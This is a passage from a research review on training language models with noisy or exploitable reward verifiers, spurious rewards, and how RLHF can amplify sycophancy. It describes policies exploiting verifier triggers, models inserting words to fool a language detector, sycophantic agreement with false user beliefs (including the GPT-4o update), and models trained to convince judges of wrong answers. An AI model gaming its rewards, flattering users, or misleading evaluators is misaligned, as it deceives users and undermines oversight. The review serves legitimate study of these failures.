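Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as a rule that accuracy loss follows the product of the two quantities. The four examples don't fit this rule, because the phrase with a slightly negative product did no harm and both phrases with positive products did some. Egashira and colleagues' own account is closer to a two-by-two classification. A common trigger that goes with wrong answers causes collapse. A rare one disappears, because most groups don't contain it and the reward in those groups favours other ways of answering. A trigger that goes with correct answers spreads with them, whether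 it was common or rare. Accuracy then stalls, because the policy earns full reward without getting better at arithmetic.

All the phrases had initial frequencies between 5% and 15%, and each had only one training run, so the boundary between "common" and "rare" is uncertain. Still, both quantities describe the base model, so the same verifier error can ruin one model's training but have little effect on another's. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in training, and it learned about as well with the "python" verifier as with a perfect one.

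A verifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted near misses both above and below the correct answer and restricted it to accept them on only one side. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained models were worse, apparently because the reward pushed them consistently towards overestimates or underestimates. The effect of a false reward also depends on how reliably its trigger earns it. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

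False negatives of this kind usually do less damage because a policy can learn to avoid them. When one verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at the math problems, though later than usual.

Verifiers can have exploitable errors even when nobody has tampered with them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept stock openings. After a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty responses, much as Gemma-2B did with its safety reward model.

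By contrast, a policy may find nothing to exploit in weak unit tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow in any family. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The tests' errors were scattered over many tasks, and no single word or format would trigger them all.

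### Good enough or destructive?

Plesner and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the type of error, since Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random and Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes. That explains much of the disagreement, but some of it is about what counts as good enough. A developer who can't afford better labels might well accept a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise.

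Some earlier evidence for robustness also came from data that was less noisy than it looked. Zhu and Kang checked 20 labels from the supposedly all-wrong dataset by hand and found that 8 were right. These had been marked wrong because the answer key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the labels.

The base model matters at least as much as the noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained on wrong labels that should be especially harmful. Each wrong label was the model's most frequent wrong answer in 96 responses to the problem. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, as if they had memorised the errors. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found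 that tolerance for noisy rewards depends on how well a model already handles the type of task, and both models it tested could tolerate them on some tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from one family of models and one subject. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data may include some of the older benchmarks. Zhu and Kang guarded against this by including two competitions held after their model's release, and the database experiment extends their result beyond mathematics. The evidence on exploitable errors in controlled conditions comes largely from Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums.

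### What correction achieves

If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct the reward directly. Replacing each reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r-\rho_+}{J}$$

makes correct responses earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. With 20% of each error, an accepted response gets 1.33 and a rejected one −0.33. As $J$ shrinks, these numbers grow. With 45% of each error, they are 5.5 and −4.5, so each update becomes much noisier. GRPO's own normalisation would also cancel the correction, so the published methods apply theirs after that step.

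Gupta and Joshi report a large gain for a version by Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate. This version estimates the rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected responses. When the verifier wrongly rejected certain formats, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

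In Zhu and Kang's experiments with half the labels wrong, neither the same correction nor four other modified algorithms did better than plain GRPO. The correction relies on an average error rate, but $J$ is 1 on questions with a right key and $-m$ on questions with a wrong one, so rescaling by an average strengthens both the good and bad updates. The rewards don't show which questions have the wrong key, so someone has to check the labels. In the database experiment, doing so removed the 5% to 12% loss.

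Repairing the verifier can also work. Gupta and Joshi's TinyV uses a small model to review only the responses that a rule-based checker rejects. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. Judges with exploitable errors can be fine-tuned on known triggers, which prevented all eight collapses in one set of experiments. A new search then found other triggers that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a different policy, or the same one trained for longer, might still exploit them.

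Egashira and colleagues tried switching to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten was mostly enough for runs that would otherwise have stalled to improve slowly. When the trigger was "python", this only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so its steps had no effect and the policies learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

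## Why can a reward that carries no information improve a model?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a reward decided by coin toss raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The coin-toss reward has a $J$ of zero, so it shouldn't teach a model anything about mathematics.

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward:

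| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | The majority answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

The incorrect labels may still have carried some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right answer, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound. A response also had to state a readable answer to match any label.

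Neither point applies to the random reward. It also improved the model when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though at different speeds. GRPO compares each response with its group, so when most rewarded responses are correct, most penalised ones are too. The fact that many rewarded answers happen to be correct therefore doesn't explain the gain.

The effect depended heavily on the model. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under the random, format and incorrect-label rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, every reward except the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

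### Code that nobody runs

Before reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output itself, often accurately. It answered correctly in 60.9% of the responses with code, compared with 28.0% of those written only in prose. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by how the model answered them before and after 150 training steps with random rewards. The problem counts below are inferred from their reported percentages.

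| Before → after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Code → prose | 57 | 59.6% | 71.9% |
| Prose → code | 142 | 23.9% | 69.0% |
| Prose → prose | 33 | 45.5% | 93.9% |

The model solved 78 more problems than before, and the problems it switched from prose to code account for 64 of them. On this evidence, most of the improvement came from using an existing method more often.

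Two interventions support this. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, while the same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward given only for the word "python". Within 20 steps, the model wrote code in over 99% of its responses, and its accuracy rose at least as much as with the forced opening. But Egashira and colleagues' "python" verifier severely damaged two other models' arithmetic. The tasks differed, and so did what each model tended to write after "python".

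Code can't fully explain the improvement. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without Python, its benefit disappeared, but the incorrect-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 under the same restriction. The model may also have improved in other ways, such as repeating text less.

### How clipping could favour a habit

None of this explains why random rewards should favour code over prose. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Training makes several updates from each batch. For each token, it tracks the ratio $w$ of the current probability to the probability when the model generated the batch, and it maximises

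$$\min\big(wA,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. A rewarded token stops gaining once its probability has risen by 20%, and a penalised token stops losing once it has fallen by 20%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts with a probability of 0.85 and has an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its clipping limits are 0.68 and 1.02, and between them the two advantages cancel on average. If earlier updates have lowered the token's probability to 0.65, an advantage of +1 still pushes it up but an advantage of −1 has no effect, so the average push is +0.5. The matching downward push would begin above 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore push a common token like this one only upward, but it can push a token that starts at 0.5, with limits of 0.4 and 0.6, in either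 direction.

This treats each token alone. Suppose the only alternative to the common token starts at a probability of 0.15, with clipping limits of 0.12 and 0.18. When the common token rises above 0.88, the alternative falls below 0.12, and clipping pushes it back up. With two options, clipping mostly pulls both back towards their starting probabilities, though the pull is twice as strong when the common token has dropped below 0.68. It isn't obvious that this would make a habit grow over hundreds of steps.

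The experiments also conflict. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, including making only one update per batch so that $w$ is always 1. Code didn't become more common, and accuracy didn't improve reliably, though it rose or fell by chance in some runs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model on the same data and found almost the reverse. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

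Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least about 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This doesn't rule clipping out, because random pushes tend to cancel while consistent ones add up. A consistent push one-seventeenth as large would match the accumulated effect of the random ones after about 290 updates ($17^2$). The runs that improved on random rewards without clipping are stronger evidence that clipping isn't necessary. Shao and colleagues nevertheless name clipping as the explanation in their February 2026 revision, after leaving the question more open in their first version.

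### Did the model remember the test?

To test whether Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 in pretraining, Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.60% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.80% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none and answered 2% correctly.

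That is strong evidence that the model had seen much of the test. Wu and colleagues checked whether this explains the gains by training the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the base model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, which faded on 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

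This counts against the idea that random rewards improve mathematical ability in general. It is weaker evidence that the MATH-500 gains came from remembered answers, because the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They require long decimal calculations, and the model may have had no better method for these that it wasn't already using. The correct reward also gave partial credit for near misses, so it was more informative than the usual reward of 0 or 1.

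Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers then copied activations from a version of Qwen trained on spurious rewards into the base model, one layer at a time. The share of the improvement that carried over stayed high up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama did not show this pattern. Yan and colleagues conclude that these middle layers trigger the retrieval of memorised answers, and report that scaling certain neurons there can strengthen or suppress the effect.

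The weak point is their choice of examples, because they treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Many of the problems that the model switched from solving in prose to solving in code in Shao and colleagues' experiment would meet that definition, so the layers might partly control the choice of method. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in a benchmark problem change, which can't be explained by recall of a stored answer. But when they retold problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised the kind of solution that goes with a familiar wording, in which case recall and code reasoning are partly the same thing.

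### Prompt format, confidence and strength

Some of the improvement may only undo the effect of a bad prompt rather than reflect new ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the question comes in the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it already had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by Shao and colleagues' team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4% (apparently percentage points) over the default prompt, which is nearly the whole gain from random rewards, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples.

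Reward training might also help by making the model more confident, lowering the entropy of its responses. Some researchers report gains from reducing entropy directly, but greater confidence helps only if the model already tends to favour good answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

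Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, they show that a random reward takes away, on average,

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of the advantage that a correct reward would have given the correct responses. For groups of 16, the loss is 4 with 8 correct responses and 3 with 12. But a correct reward would have given those responses exactly the same total, so on average nothing is left to improve the model. The formula can explain why strong models have steadier training, but not why they get better.

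Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. It improved with random rewards, whereas the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. However, they acknowledge signs that MATH-500 was in the training data of both the Llama base model and its teacher, so contamination could still explain the improvement.

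### Same responses, same coin tosses

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it learns from. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one trained on 5 billion more tokens from a selection with more high-quality and task-focused text. The researchers saved responses from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same responses and rewards. They repeated this 16 times, with 500 updates per run, and tested the results on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

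| Responses from | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of responses, so the quality of the responses can't be the only cause. Chen and colleagues' account doesn't explain this difference, because both versions had the same number of correct responses rewarded by chance. Contamination also probably doesn't explain it, since the problems were new.

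However, luck strongly affects these averages. With the earlier version's responses, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 runs must have gained only about 0.4 points on average, less than the earlier version's 0.6. The comparison with the later version's responses is more convincing, because removing its best run still leaves an average gain of nearly 12 points.

Random drift might produce this pattern when a useful habit starts out rare, but it can't explain why code reliably became more common in Qwen. Suppose a habit appears in 10% of responses, and random updates move its log-odds up or down by 3 with equal chance. The habit then ends at 69% or 0.5%, an average of 35%. The runs that drifted up would improve greatly, while the rest would lose little. But a habit that starts at 65%, like Qwen's use of code, would end at 97% or 8%, an average of 53%, which is lower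 than where it started.

Mao and colleagues also trained OLMo-2 checkpoints on their own fresh responses. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end of general pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. After the extra 5 billion tokens, random rewards added 26.8 points, with four of eight runs reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. The stages describe these runs well enough, but a checkpoint's response to random rewards is a noisy measure of what it can do.

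In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and write the answer on a marked line. The model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random tokens can't teach a model to solve maths problems, so the model that improved had probably learned to use the requested format and show its reasoning more consistently. Mao and colleagues allow that it may only have become better at producing answers it could already work out.

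Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute over Qwen unresolved because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. Several explanations could be true at once. Qwen2.5-Math had seen many of the test problems, had an effective method that it used only part of the time, and did badly with its default prompt. In each case, the improvement came from what was already in the prior. The random reward supplied no information about the answers, so it could do little for models that lacked these hidden advantages.

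### Is a change of style a loss of ability?

Unlike Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which benefited from writing more code, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B benefited from writing less. It wrote code in 92.2% of its responses and got 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of its prose answers. Shao and colleagues found that 93.9% of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to prose. A supervised fine-tuned OLMo2 model also did better with less code. Format and incorrect-label rewards made it worse, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points when only responses without Python could earn those rewards. We therefore can't judge from the amount of code alone whether a model has lost an ability.

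It's also hard to tell from ordinary test scores whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B got worse at answering in prose. After random-reward training it answered only 90 problems in prose and got 80% of them right, but the problems it still answered that way may have been easy. A fair test would make the model answer the same problems in prose before and after training, with several attempts at each. In the run with correct rewards, code became more common at first, then gradually less common as the model's prose answers improved, which hints that the ability to reason in prose survives training.

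Two results may be signs of real loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 268 problems in code both before and after random-reward training, and it got nine fewer of them right afterward, although a difference that small in one run could be chance. The rising perplexity in Yan and colleagues' experiment is more worrying, because Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both questions and answers without any compensating gain. The training damaged what they had learned in pretraining, though perplexity can't show whether they lost particular facts or methods.

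## Does training on human approval make models give up correct answers?

A model that correctly names Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia may agree with a user who writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but I'm not sure." Researchers call agreeing with a user's false belief, whether stated or implied, sycophancy. If raters like responses that agree with the user, the reward will favour Sydney for this user and Melbourne for a user who thinks the capital is Melbourne. This teaches the model to agree with users rather than that a particular city is the capital, so it may still answer correctly when the user doesn't suggest an answer.

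In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This result doesn't show how training on those preferences changes a model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more sycophantic policy.

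### From the rater to the policy

Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty weight used here, so the formulas below are converted. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their first theorem is the covariance rule already given for accuracy, applied here to the rate of agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

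Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger reward weights among the base model's own responses. If the base model agrees with probability $p$, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over corrections. When β is large, so that the reward exerts little pressure, this is roughly

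$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta} \times \big(\text{mean reward for agreeing} - \text{mean reward for correcting}\big).$$

The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap. With $p$ = 20%, a gap of 1 and β = 10, agreement rises by about 1.6 percentage points.

Under strong pressure, agreement can move in the opposite direction from the one the mean gap suggests, because the exponential gives so much weight to rare high scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is very well argued, scores 3. The mean gap favours agreement by 0.7. At β = 2, agreement rises from 20% to 23%, but at β = 0.5 it falls to 4%, because the policy concentrates on the corrections that score 3. Similarly, a few very high-scoring sycophantic responses could increase agreement even when the mean gap favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result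 for best-of-n selection, with a power of each response's reward percentile in place of the exponential.

To trace the reward gap back to raters, they pair every agreeing response with every correction, take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response in each pair, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap.

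The reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10%, perhaps because they are grovelling, win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. If the formula doesn't describe the raters exactly, the bias has to outweigh the error in the fit. With all preference probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the proof guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only if the average log-odds exceed 0.22, which corresponds to a preference of about 55%.

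Raters might favour responses that agree with the user because agreeing seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person holds the misconception.

### Does confidence protect a correct answer?

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base model almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues write that this "effectively eliminates the amplification effect" for a base model that is confident in its own knowledge. Their claim holds when the pressure is weak. For example, with β = 10 and a gap of 1, a model that agrees 1% of the time starts to agree only about 0.1 percentage points more often.

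It doesn't hold under strong pressure, because the small $p(1-p)$ is then multiplied by a large number. By the log-odds rule, the same gap at β = 0.1 would raise this model's agreement from 1% to 99.6%, if it produced enough agreeing responses for the reward to reinforce.

The relevant confidence is the model's confidence after it has read the user's claim. A model that assigns 99% probability to Canberra when asked for Australia's capital may be much less sure when the user says the capital is Sydney.

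### How often the reward favours agreement

To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken belief. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences.

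Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing responses did on roughly 30–40%. That share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" prompts and about the same for all the reward models, so using a larger model didn't help.

The figure is approximate for other reasons too. The two instructions may have changed the tone or length of the responses as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred the more encouraging style. Their list of prompt templates includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. Agreeing with the user would be correct in that case, so including those prompts would inflate the share.

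They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sampled N responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model that had not supplied the scored responses, and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction well, although it involves selection from a fixed model. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point, but this is weaker evidence because it compares only one pair of models and most of the measured gaps went against agreement. Average sycophancy can still rise in that case if the gaps that favour agreement are larger or occur on prompts where the model is less sure.

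### A penalty for agreement

If the reward gap causes the increase, subtracting it from the reward should prevent the increase. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, as measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model does. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary RLHF reaches it with the reward $r - \lambda A$, where

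$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

If every agreeing response scores 1 and every correction scores 0, λ is 1, which equals the gap between the scores. With this λ, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training still agrees 20% of the time afterward. In the example with a few excellent corrections, λ is zero at β = 0.5 because training already reduces agreement at that value of β.

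The penalty does not change the base model's sycophancy, so a model that agreed with 60% of false claims before reward training will still agree with 60% afterwards.

The penalty is also hard to apply in practice because it covers only prompts in which the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Penalising all agreement would punish the model for agreeing that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The system also needs a detector for agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a claim implicitly. They propose a less demanding version with a single λ for the whole dataset, but tested neither version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who made best-of-n selection less sycophantic by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

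### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

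OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company wrote that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory feature strengthened the effect. Some expert testers had concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because its other results were good.

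This account fits the theory well. Suppose the main reward scores correction 1 point above agreement, while the ratings score agreement 3 points above correction. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the combined reward is 0.2 points higher for correction. At 70% and 30%, it is 0.2 points higher for agreement. A modest change in the mixture can therefore reverse the direction of training. The people who rate ChatGPT's responses also wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most bias.

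However, this explanation is OpenAI's own diagnosis, not a controlled comparison. The behaviour it describes is mostly emotional validation, which isn't evidence that the model gave up correct answers. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI later added a reward to GPT-5's training to reduce sycophancy.

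### Does sycophancy begin with human approval?

Some evidence suggests that models start agreeing with users before RLHF. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Later studies differ on whether the cause is pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families whose developers had released a checkpoint from every training stage. One of their tests, SycEval, bears closely on whether models give up correct answers. A model answers a mathematical or medical question, and a simulated user then disputes the answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The table shows how often models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

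| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training made two of the three models less likely to abandon correct answers. On the two other tests, which measure agreement with opinions and excessive support for a user's self-image, most of the increase in sycophancy occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

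The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came between preference training and the final model, when OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. That period included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so direct human approval can't be the whole explanation.

Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that could be used to make the model more or less sycophantic, and they measured how strongly the training data activated that direction. The four datasets that activated it most strongly were all for supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues consider this suggestive, because training on data that activates a direction doesn't necessarily strengthen it.

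Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts that preference training increases sycophancy only under certain conditions, so these results don't refute it. The three families' developers also used DPO or a related method instead of PPO. Supervised fine-tuning can reflect human approval too, because developers may use example responses written by models already trained with RLHF.

### Influence and firmness

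A model can also abandon fewer answers without becoming less sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a change of answer depends both on how far the user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. They used multiple-choice questions so that they could read the probability of each option directly. Their measure of firmness is the log-odds of the model's answer $a$ over the option $x$ that the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces it:

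$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid \text{suggestion})}{p(x \mid \text{suggestion})}.$$

The model can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the initial lead. A push of 2 would switch a model that favours Canberra 80/20 (a lead of 1.4), but not one that favours it 99/1 (a lead of 4.6). Training that increases the initial lead can therefore make a model abandon fewer answers, even if the user's claims influence it as much as before.

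Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Base models haven't had preference training, so it can't have created this deference, which probably comes from pretraining on text in which experts are usually right.

A user's incorrect claim also makes it easier for reward training to shift a confident model toward the wrong answer. If the claim adds 2 to the log-odds of Sydney in the 99/1 model, the probability of Sydney rises from 1% to 7% before any reward training. A reward gap of 1 at β = 0.5 then adds another 2 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 36%. Without the claim, the same reward would have raised it only to 7%.

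The results were different when users objected after the model had answered. When a user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models largely kept their answers. Every model with later training dropped correct answers more often than its base did, however firmly the answers were held. When the objection also named another option, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance. The models seem to have learned something more like "change the answer when the user objects", because if training had added a fixed amount to the log-odds of agreeing, firm answers should have survived more often.

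This conflicts with the SycEval results, in which base models abandoned the most answers. Differences between the tests might explain the conflict. SycEval uses free-form answers and rebuttals with arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used lettered options and a bare objection. Base models are also poor at conversation, so some of their changed answers on SycEval may have had little to do with the user. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, points out that SycEval varies the timing and strength of its rebuttals together, so their effects are hard to separate. The finding about bare objections seems more reliable in that respect, but it covers only fairly small models.

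More recent commercial models still often give in when users push wrong answers. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the models' answers were sycophantic 57.9% of the time on average. The rate was lower when the user appealed to authority (45.1%) or claimed that other people agreed (39.8%). When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the rate of sycophancy in the models' reasoning ranged from 31.5% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 78.9% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Without checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, nobody can say how much of this sycophancy comes from training on human approval.

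### Making wrong answers more convincing

Training on approval might also make a model better at defending wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested this on QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and APPS, a set of programming problems. For QuALITY, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One was fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and the other was a general model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For APPS, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

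Wen and colleagues then paid 35 people to judge the QuALITY answers and 10 computing students to judge the programs. The judges had 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program, and didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after training. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong responses they accepted, calculated on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

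| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

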